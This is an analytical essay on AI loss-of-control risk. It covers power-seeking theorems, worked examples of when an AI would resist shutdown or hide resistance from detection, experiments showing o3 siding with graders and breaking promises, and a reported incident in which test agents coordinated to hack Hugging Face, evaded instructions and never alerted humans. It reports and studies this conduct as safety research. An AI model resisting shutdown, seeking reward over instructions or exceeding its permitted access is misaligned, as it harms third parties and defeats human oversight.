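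Their claim that the later stages would be "effectively irreversible" is weaker if the AI has no drive. Systems like B would not resist being replaced. If voters still controlled the government and the government controlled the machines, a new law could restore human judges and managers, although people would need time to relearn the work. Recovery becomes impossible only if everyone with an interest in changing course has lost the authority to do it. That could happen if a few owners kept the authority for themselves, which resembles a slow coup, or if companies and ministries went on competing with no person able to stop them. All of humanity, rather than most of it, would lose control only in something like the second case.

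### When nobody can outlive the ruler

People who think the point of no return is an AI with a drive can accept that obedient AI might do enormous harm. They can still answer that the people misusing it have human weaknesses. Opponents can deter them with threats, turn their allies against them or, failing that, outlive them. A capable AI with a drive might have none of these weaknesses.

Aguirre gives a version of this answer when he says that decent institutions with their own AI can probably manage AI tools. But he limits this claim to tools about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, and AI has since become much more capable. He also wants no one to build smarter-than-human AGI, even if a government or company could control it, because it would concentrate power in their hands.

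Deterrence does little against someone who is willing to die, and there is little to gain from dividing a ruler's allies if they are machines. Outliving the ruler is a more dependable hope, but in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill explains how AI might remove it. A dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. The power could give that AGI authority over every military and police system, and store copies of it in many places in case of attack. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the power could reload the original AGI to check that they had not drifted from the constitution's original meaning.

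Such an AGI would keep enforcing the constitution after its makers died, whatever later generations told it to do. By the definition used here, it would have a drive that people gave it on purpose. The most durable form of human tyranny therefore involves an AI with both capability and drive.

A ruler might also use AI to make their rule permanent. AI-driven medicine might let the ruler live indefinitely while systems like B obeyed every order, or the ruler might be able to design successors who shared the same values. Either way, the rule would be permanent only if no outside power could overthrow it, either because none was left or because defence had become much easier than attack. In that case, waiting for the regime to end would not help, and people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI having wanted it.

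A ruler would not need all of these means at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can at first secure power for only ten years, but use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Their chance of keeping power indefinitely depends on whether the risk of being overthrown falls. A regime that faces a 20 per cent risk every decade has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting a century, and is almost certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 20 per cent but halves at each new stage, the regime has about a 65 per cent chance of never falling. The best time to resist would be the first ten years, when the ruler was still mortal and many people might expect to outlive the regime.

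## Whether having a goal leads to seeking survival and power

Anyone who puts the threshold at capability plus drive has to explain why a machine whose only goal is to build a power plant would care about power or even its own survival. If a system with a drive always let people correct it, they could always recover. The usual explanation is that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. This explanation doesn't depend on evolution, so even if Drexler and Boudry are right that machines have no survival instinct, capable machines with goals might still try to survive.

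### Useful for almost any goal

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known form in 2012. Researchers call it the instrumental convergence thesis. Bostrom defines it as the claim that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain things because these would make them more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in many different circumstances. The philosopher Christian Tarsney quotes this definition in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). A final goal is one that an agent values for its own sake. The usual list includes staying in operation, keeping the same final goals, gaining resources and information, becoming more intelligent and keeping options open.

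Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of an AI whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems. The AI could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs, even though money has nothing to do with mathematics.

The thesis applies only to a system that has final goals and acts on them, and Bales and his co-authors think this assumption may need more scrutiny. System A, the question-answerer from the power-plant example, falls outside it. Some systems with goals are also exceptions. An agent that wanted only to do nothing, for example, would have no use for money. Some items on the list are also more doubtful than others. Bales and colleagues report an argument by Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the improved version's goals, the same problem its developers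 have with it.

### When it pays to resist being switched off

Suppose a system assigns a value of 1 to finishing a task and no value to anything else. There is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this at a loss of 0.02, perhaps by spending some of its time copying itself to another computer. The expected value is 0.90 if it accepts the risk and 0.98 if it resists. A system that chooses the option with the higher expected value will resist, even though it has no fear of death and nobody gave it the goal of surviving.

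In this example, resisting is the better choice whenever the system would lose less than 0.10 by doing so, because it expects to lose 0.10 if it doesn't resist. Several changes to the example would make it better to accept the risk.

| Version of the example | Accept the risk | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| The system cares only about its current answer, which it will finish either way | 1.00 | 0.98 |
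| The system counts resisting as a further loss of 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| The system values being switched off at 1, the same as finishing | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Resisting works half the time, and failure means certain switch-off | 0.90 | 0.48 |

A system that cares only about its current answer has no incentive to seek survival or power, because nothing that happens afterwards matters to it. But it would also have no reason of its own to order turbines today for a plant that opens in three years. Someone else would have to plan for the long run, as people do in Drexler's design.

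A penalty for resisting works only if it is large compared with what is at stake. If the task were worth 10 instead of 1, resisting would bring 9.78 and accepting the risk only 9.00, with the same penalty. The penalty is also weaker if it depends on detection. Suppose the system loses the 0.20 only if someone notices the resistance, and the chance of that is 30 per cent. The expected penalty is then 0.06, so resisting brings 0.92 and is again better than accepting the risk, which brings 0.90. Developers who punished only the resistance they saw would give the system a reason to hide it. The penalty is more reliable if the system dislikes the act of resisting, whether or not anyone is watching.

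Indifference is hard to get right. In the example, the system accepts the risk as long as it values being switched off at more than 0.8. If that value rises much above 1, the system does better by provoking people into switching it off. The safe range also shrinks as resisting gets easier. If a more capable system could prevent the switch-off by giving up only 0.001, it would have to value being switched off at more than 0.99. A truly indifferent system also has no reason to keep its off switch working, so people would have to maintain it themselves.

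In the last row of the table, the goal is unchanged, but the system is bad at resisting, so it is better off not trying. With the numbers given here, it should resist only if its chance of success is above 92 per cent. The same goal can therefore lead a strong system to resist and a weak one not to.

### Whether a system would protect its goal

People who want to stop an agent can also change its instructions. The argument above might apply even to System B, which builds power plants and stops when the company cancels. A cancellation would remove B's reason to continue, but B might have a reason to prevent the cancellation. If B wants a finished plant, a 10 per cent chance that the company will cancel is as bad as a 10 per cent chance of being switched off. B could reduce that chance by hiding cost overruns from the board, or by arranging not to receive the cancellation email.

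This problem disappears if B wants to do whatever the company currently asks. A cancellation then changes what B has to do, but B loses nothing by its own standards. To count as B, a system needs this kind of goal, or at least one under which a change of instructions isn't a loss.

Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent would protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that when an agent abandons a goal, it is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. Someone who stops wanting to be a pianist isn't irrational for skipping practice, because the practice served a goal they no longer have.

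This seems right about an agent that drops its own goal. It is less reassuring when people are about to change the goal, because the agent still has its old goal until then and could stop them. Rationality alone may not require the agent to care what happens after the change. But a system that wants a finished plant cares about something in the world, and it can foresee that the plant won't get built if its successor wants something else.

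### What is best for most goals

The switch-off calculation covers one goal at a time, and a critic could say that it works only because of the numbers chosen. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a result about most goals at once. They begin with a scenario from Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, who imagined an agent turning the planet and everyone on it into computing resources to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They contrast this with the view of LeCun, Zador, Pinker and others, who suspected that such fears come from treating machines as if they were human.

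In the paper's model, an agent moves between a fixed set of states. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving each state a value, and the agent always takes the best route according to that function. Mathematicians call this kind of environment a Markov decision process.

Suppose the agent comes to a fork where the left path leads to one end state, in which it will stay permanently, and the right path leads to a choice of three. We don't know what the agent wants, so we draw a value for each end state independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four is equally likely to have the highest value, so going right is best three times in four. If the left path means being switched off and the right path leads to a choice of 99 other end states, going right is best 99 times in 100, even though we haven't assumed that the agent values survival.

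The argument also works without random draws. There are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four end states, and 18 of them put the highest value on the right. Swapping values between the two sides turns any goal that favours going left into one that favours going right. The general theorem uses this symmetry. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many rearrangements of any goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller.

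Turner and colleagues similarly define power as how well an agent can do on average over many possible goals. Suppose each state's value is drawn independently, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, the average value of that state. An agent that can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average value of the better one.

The theorem also applies to the video game Pac-Man. Suppose going left would run the player into a ghost and end the game, while going in other directions would leave thousands of possible futures open. The theorem implies that avoiding the ghost is best under most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's usual score.

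The result depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent chooses perfectly.
- It cares about its average reward over an endless future, so anything temporary counts for nothing. An agent that cared only about its next step would have no preference for the right-hand path, because each path has just one next state.
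- Switching the agent off puts it in a single end state that it can never leave.
- Every rearrangement of a goal counts equally, however unlikely a developer would be to choose it.

Real systems don't exactly satisfy any of these assumptions. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* addresses the first two by considering a range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random or learn as they go. The last assumption matters more for predicting what real AI will do, because developers do not choose goals at random.

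Turner and colleagues say that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjecture that such agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, though they admit they don't yet understand formally when seeking power means taking it from someone else. But even in their model, there is an environment where gaining power is a detour for most goals, because average power is high in a place that most goals give an agent no reason to visit.

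### What the theorems leave out

The proofs mattered because there was little other evidence. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (October 2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power against its developers' wishes. She still thought that strong conceptual arguments and formal proofs justified expecting it in some future systems. She interviewed six researchers, none of them sceptics, and several said that experiments were only a small part of why they were concerned.

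Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the proofs can't carry this much weight. People who worry about power-seeking AI often move between claims of very different strength:

- Power would help agents to achieve many different goals.
- Many intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
- They will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, people will permanently lose control.

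Thorstad grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people pursue some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone arguing that AI would cause a catastrophe has to show that it would accept the permanent loss of human control in order to achieve its other aims.

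He thinks the theorems fall short of this. Some prove only that agents will keep their options open and avoid being switched off. An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares goes further. It divides the universe into regions and lets a superintelligent agent move resources between them. The agent readily takes resources from a region it cares nothing about if it can use them elsewhere. This would be very bad for any people living in that region. But the argument depends on the agent caring nothing about people, which is in dispute.

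That criticism is strong against predictions of world conquest, but weaker against the argument for irreversibility. A system could make a mistake permanent without wanting to rule the world, just by keeping people from correcting it, and avoiding switch-off is one of the tendencies the theorems do cover. The power this takes depends on how hard people try to correct the mistake, ranging from very little to evade one careless operator for an afternoon to an enormous amount to evade several determined governments forever.

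Thorstad also objects to using simple reinforcement learning to model the thinking of an AI wise enough to overcome humanity. He notes that current AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgements, so he thinks it takes an argument to show that a far more capable one would fail to see what is wrong with disempowering people. He accepts that it might see this and not care, but wants an argument for that as well.

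The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow uses decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were chosen at random. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow finds that rationality alone makes such agents tend to preserve their options and current aims, and to leave less of the future to chance. Gallow does not think it also makes them tend to seek power.

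This list is much shorter than Bostrom's, but two of its three items would matter a great deal in an AI. Being switched off ends an agent's options, and retraining may end its current aims. Given Gallow's results, though, we can't be confident that such tendencies will be strong. A bias in what randomly chosen agents prefer could be slight, or some other desire could outweigh it in most real cases.

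Bales and colleagues point out that studying random desires weakens both the negative and the positive results. Developers' intentions, training data and technical limits all shape the goals of real systems. A goal that is rare among all possible goals may be common among those that developers create. In the fork example, six of the 24 arrangements send the agent left, and a designer who wanted that outcome would only need to choose one of them.

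Designers choose a training process, but they don't directly choose the goal that results. Bales and colleagues describe an experiment by Shah and others in which an AI system learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. Shields protected it from the monsters, so it learned to collect those too. When the researchers moved it to an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, although this was now a waste of effort. The system had learned to protect itself because that was useful in training. Nobody would have predicted this behavior from a theorem about random goals or from the intended goal alone.

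### When power is worth the risk

Tarsney tries to preserve what is true in the thesis. In his model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. The agent can have any preferences among these outcomes, and it chooses whatever it expects to satisfy them best. He counts an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the outcomes.

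One situation gives an agent more power than another if it lets the agent do everything the other does and more. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly chosen preferences is more likely to choose the situation with more power, and is almost certain to do so if the extra power improves its position in every direction. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could usually get much the same result as a destroyed one by choosing to do nothing, and it has other options too.

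Gallow objected that a similar idea makes the thesis true but uninteresting, because an ability gained without sacrifice can never harm an agent. Tarsney replies that the agent may also be willing to sacrifice something for extra power, or to run some risk to get it. But he accepts that real choices rarely fit the pattern, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another.

Tarsney shows how much this matters with an example involving four outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise any one outcome to a 50 per cent chance, leaving the rest at about 17 per cent each. An agent that is happy with three of the four outcomes should rule out the bad one, which guarantees that it will be satisfied, whereas the other option would satisfy it only five times in six. An agent that wants just one outcome should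 raise that outcome's chance to a half, because ruling out one of the others would give it only one chance in three. Nobody can say which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could predict such choices for every kind of agent.

The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. No other position would serve the agent's goals better, whatever they are. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is much more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining such power. Even they might not try if their prospects were already very good or if trying would require them to sacrifice a lot. If no agent can hope for anything like absolute power, the thesis may be of little use in predicting what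 agents will do.

Whether an agent should try to seize control depends on both its chance of success and its other prospects. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. If leaving people in charge is worth 0.6, it should try only when its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If leaving people in charge is worth only 0.1, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. Greater ability raises the chance of success, while having goals that people are willing to help with raises the value of leaving them in charge.

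So capability gives an AI both the means to carry out a drive and part of the motive to resist, because resistance becomes a better plan as its chance of success rises. This supports the view that the danger comes from capability and drive together. But if rivals of similar strength could defeat an attempt, resistance would be less likely to succeed and peace would be more attractive.

Seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from other people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by suggesting it. In his sense, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way. An AI whose goals fit well with what people want could therefore gain a great deal of power without anyone else losing much they cared about, at least while its goals stayed that way.

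Tarsney does not claim to know how likely this is. He says a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, but he leaves open whether aligning AI will be difficult and whether the goals of real systems will be even roughly random.

### How much the thesis predicts

*Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (Arepo, 2026) argues for giving up the idea altogether. Arepo, who claims no expertise in the field, places the thesis among sweeping predictions made before there was evidence, few of which have come true. The essay's view is that the thesis is defined too vaguely to predict much and probably can't be repaired, and that people concerned about AI safety still rely on it heavily when they forecast an AI takeover.

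"Incoherent" is too strong, because Tarsney defines exactly what it would mean for agents to be at least as likely, more likely or almost certain to choose a more powerful position, and proves that some kinds of power meet these definitions. But his results also support part of Arepo's complaint, since the exact versions cover few real choices. Arepo's point about prediction is stronger. A statement about most possible goals gives no probability for what a particular company's next model will do, and someone who already expects a takeover can easily read too much into it.

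The thesis might also fail to account for some of the power-seeking that does occur. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, argues that training can give models a tendency to seek power without reasoning that it would help them. An agent that made the calculations above would hold off while it was weak, but one with this trained tendency might make a hopeless attempt anyway and do real damage.

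## What tests and incidents show about goals in present models

In autumn 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience how OpenAI's GPT-4 had tricked a person. The model couldn't solve a CAPTCHA, one of the visual puzzles websites use to keep out robots, so it asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire one another for odd jobs, to solve it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people, and one of the programme's hosts called the example terrifying.

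Amanda Gefter, writing in Quanta Magazine in April 2026, calls the story "wildly misleading". The Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, kept transcripts that show how much the researchers had arranged. In her account, as summarised in Developments Today's *Fear-first stories about AI are spreading faster than the systems themselves*, the researchers told the model to hire a human and gave it a fake name. According to Scientia Mag's *The psychology behind our AI horror stories*, they also told it to use TaskRabbit and supplied a credit card. The card would explain how an AI that needed help with a CAPTCHA managed to pay anybody, a question raised in the blog post *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*.

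Few people could have known this at first, because OpenAI had published only a broad outline of the test when Vice's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker By Pretending to Be ‘Vision-Impaired’ Human* reported it in the week of GPT-4's release.

GPT-4 did tell the worker something false, but it didn't need a will of its own to do that. It had to deal with people under a made-up human name, and the text it learned from is full of excuses. The episode shows that GPT-4 had some skill at imitating people while working on an assigned goal. It doesn't show what GPT-4 would do if nobody had told it to hire anyone. Harari's practical worry still holds in a weaker form, because a fraudster could give a model the same instructions.

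### Telling the explanations apart

An AI system that lies or cheats may be pursuing an assigned goal too hard, imitating people or characters in the text it learned from, or seeking reward from whatever grades its work. Or it may have a drive, which new instructions would not remove. A single incident often fits several of these explanations, but researchers can separate them by changing one thing at a time.

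| Explanation | What should change the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Assigned goal pursued too hard | A clearer instruction or a different task |
| Imitation of human text | A situation that does not resemble a familiar role or story |
| Reward-seeking | A different belief about what the grader rewards |
| Drive | None of these, unless the drive is itself a drive for reward |

The exception in the last row matters because the best recent experiments are about reward-seeking, and a strong enough tendency to seek reward would be a drive.

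### How to test for reward-seeking

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Alexander Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. A model hacks its reward when it scores well by doing something its designers did not intend. It seeks reward when it works out what would score well and acts accordingly. A boat-racing program that kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race hacked its reward, but it had no concept of a reward to seek. Conversely, a model might notice that it could cheat on a programming test but do the work honestly because it reasons that the grader would probably catch it. That model is seeking reward, even though it behaves exactly as its developers wanted.

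Good behaviour can come from either source, so observing it doesn't show which one produced it. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave models false beliefs about their graders and checked whether their behaviour followed those beliefs. The team, which includes Meinke, is from Apollo Research and OpenAI.

The researchers could not just state the false belief in the prompt, because a capable model might not believe it or might recognise that it was being tested. In one transcript, a model sided with users over the grader because it guessed that graders would reward this.

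Instead they trained the models on invented documents, such as company memos, news articles and academic papers. Some documents described a world where OpenAI's automated grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and others described a world where these preferences are reversed. The researchers generated about 4,600 documents for each side's preference, trained one copy of the model on each world's documents, and compared the code the two copies wrote. The documents covered what graders and users prefer but not how AI models respond, because a model might otherwise only imitate the models it had read about.

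Each world needs two sides with opposite preferences, because when the researchers described only one side in early trials, models inferred what the others preferred. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership agreed with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learned only what its grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the grader out of loyalty to the users.

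The measure itself is simple. Let R₁ be the rate at which a model uses double quotation marks when the grader prefers them and users do not, and R₂ the rate when users prefer them and the grader does not. The researchers calculate

Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂)).

If the rates are 80 per cent and 40 per cent, the odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3. The first odds are six times the second, so Δ is about 1.8. A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader, and zero means it sides with neither. Odds work better than percentages here because a habit that already appears almost every time can rise by only a few percentage points.

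To test the method, Højmark and his co-authors trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had learned to please.

### What happened to o3

The researchers then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users and developers, although the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader.

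Nobody will lose control of the future over quotation marks, so the researchers also tried something with moral content. A model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents taught it that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set taught the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

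| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Early in training, believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the model's odds of breaking a promise. Late in training, the same belief multiplied those odds by about 68, and the model often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

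This is strong evidence of reward-seeking, because the task and the promise were the same in both cases. Pursuing an assigned goal too hard would not explain why the result depended on what the grader liked. Imitation of human text is also an unlikely explanation, since it would not obviously make the effect grow during reinforcement learning. The best rival explanation is that the two sets of documents differed in some way nobody noticed. Højmark and colleagues balanced them for length, variety and tone, but accept that they cannot rule out such a difference.

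The result may not apply to the public version of o3, which had further training. The conclusions are also limited to the kinds of task tested, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little of this training, or the wrong kind, but one failed replication can't show which.

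Other evidence suggests that o3 is not an isolated case. After gpt-oss-120b was trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Højmark and his co-authors also cite Anthropic's findings on its own models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. So the model was using what it knew about graders, and reading its reasoning would not always have revealed this.

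### Why varied training may favour it

Whether a habit spreads during training depends on how common it is at the start and how well it pays. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts this into an equation inspired by population genetics. It describes a training method in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training reinforces the ones that do better than the rest. In each round, the weight of a behaviour grows by

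Δθ = κη · π · Ā,

where π is the share of attempts that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than average those attempts score, and κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up.

Suppose two behaviours earn the same reward, but one appears in 20 per cent of attempts and the other in 0.1 per cent. Training initially reinforces the common one 200 times as strongly. The rare one may look negligible for a long time, then spread quickly once it is common enough to be rewarded often. Finding no trace of a bad behaviour halfway through training is therefore only mildly reassuring.

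The equation is also a reason to think that imitation and reward can both shape the same behaviour. Learning from human text and example answers determines which behaviours a model starts with and how often they appear. Reinforcement learning then makes some more common and suppresses others. The Beam researchers found that behaviour before reinforcement learning helped predict behaviour afterwards, but that the frequencies could change dramatically.

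If a company trains a model on 1,000 kinds of task in equal amounts, a trick that works on only one kind earns reward in a thousandth of the training, while working out what the grader rewards may help with all 1,000. The forum post *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model, and its hypothesis is that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can become dominant even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. Each time the reasoning starts out ten times rarer, the diversity needed rises by roughly the same factor.

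Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have since developed a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), they describe checking it against real training runs. Such measurements could test arguments like the one about variety.

Paul Christiano told Nate Soares that a system which earns high reward across many situations is particularly likely to want reward, which is close to the idea that varied training favours reward-seeking. The o3 result fits this idea, but it comes from one run in which the model had both more training and more chances to learn about graders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

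Good habits can be general strategies too. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios, aimed at beneficial traits, improved results on dozens of benchmarks, including in areas outside the training. It also reports that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging, but a model that wanted to please its graders might also do well on benchmarks of good behaviour. It would help to run the false-belief test on a model trained this way.

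### Whether seeking reward amounts to a drive

A drive is a goal that new instructions do not remove and that the system pursues across situations. The late o3 seems to meet the first condition in some cases. In one transcript, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model set aside the request to satisfy the grader. The researchers say that they cherry-picked such transcripts, so this one doesn't show how often it happens. Evidence for the second condition comes almost entirely from coding.

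The danger of such a drive would depend on how far into the future its goal extends. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes an idealised model whose only goal is high reward in the current training episode. Like the system in the switch-off example, whose only goal concerned its current answer, this model has little reason to influence what happens afterwards. It might cheat constantly without trying to keep itself running after the episode ends.

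Højmark and his co-authors distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. The second model would stop pleasing graders once they could no longer affect what it cared about. It would be like system C in the power-plant example during the months when construction is on schedule. Their test can't distinguish the two models because both follow the grader as long as a grader is present.

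People could partly control the first kind of model, which tries to score well with its grader, by controlling what it believes about the grader. But when there is no grader, nothing ties its behaviour to what its developers want, and in an extreme case it might try to take over the grading. It is also hard to train away, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets the same scores as one that shares its developers' intentions.

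### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

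OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the practice programs could not be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of those involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

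OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and that the events did not affect the data of OpenAI's customers.

Wijk and colleagues looked at why 100 agents joined the attack during the hour when joining peaked. Ninety-seven showed interest in learning about or gaining access to the program that would score their work, and 89 showed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent.

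These numbers are less reliable than they look. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, do most of the reading. It made a number of errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators had no time to check its classification of motives in detail.

Other evidence still supports the overall picture, however. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer, which they had found by cheating. They could have submitted it for full marks, but some had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents kept attacking another company's systems for days, in many cases because of this mistaken belief, and did not improve their scores.

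OpenAI instructed the agents to use only the specified weakness, so an agent trying to comply would have reported that the task was impossible. Many instead looked for ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate, which makes sense only if they were trying to satisfy the scorer rather than pursuing an assigned goal too hard. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the episode as an extended version of reward hacking. By Meinke's distinction, it was also reward-seeking. Still, when the assignment is itself a test, wanting to pass it and wanting to do what one was asked are hard to separate completely.

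Much of the damage came from impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents with a solvable task needed less help. Those with an impossible one had no approved way to give up, and OpenAI found that they rarely gave up. The company now says it is training models to stop safely or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

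Training had also made such behaviour more likely. During a run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found that complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and evaluation code, became more common. Training reinforced this behaviour, and unauthorised communication between agents also increased. These increases are what one would expect of behaviours that were rare at first but earned high rewards.

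### Whether the agents had a drive of their own

The clearest evidence against a drive is that the behaviour depended heavily on the setting. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym. When OpenAI added the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. A drive should not largely disappear when the instructions change. But a reward-seeking model might treat the ChatGPT instructions as a sign that graders would now reward good conduct, so the improvement doesn't show that the model had stopped seeking reward.

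The agents were also easy to recruit. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover that. Another agent told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and it ran the code. This looks more like system B taking orders from strangers, because nobody had taught it whose orders count. It is close to the opposite of system C, which keeps its own goal whatever anyone says. OpenAI draws a similar lesson and is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

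Imitation probably explains some of the agents' style. They responded with great excitement when they discovered one another and called themselves a "swarm" or a "collective", as people in an online game might. Imitation is a weaker explanation for several days of coordinated technical work. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were supposed to work in teams.

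Only a cancellation in the middle of their work would have shown whether these agents had a drive, though, and nobody told them that the task was cancelled. Early on 12 July many runs ended at the same moment, apparently because an outside process stopped them. The next day Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, but this did not cancel their task. In the examples that Wijk and his co-authors quote, agents noticed that their access no longer worked, and they waited or told the others.

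### Agents that declined

Some agents refused to carry out all or part of the attack. One recognised it as malicious and decided to avoid it. Another kept using stolen access but would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, because of the ethical risk. A third asked the group whether to email a researcher for data, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as manipulation of a real person. OpenAI quotes others that saw what the group was doing, called it unethical and left.

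Copies of the same model therefore made different choices in similar circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed drive to attack and suggests that the model's ethical training had some effect. But as the attack grew, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them soon joined. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

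Refusals protect people very little when there are many agents. If nine in ten of the 1,200 had declined, 120 would have remained. A single agent could have done far more good by alerting a human, but none did. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered doing so. One reasoned that reporting the problem wasn't its task, and others saw no obvious way to reach anyone.

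### Agents that gave up their own runs

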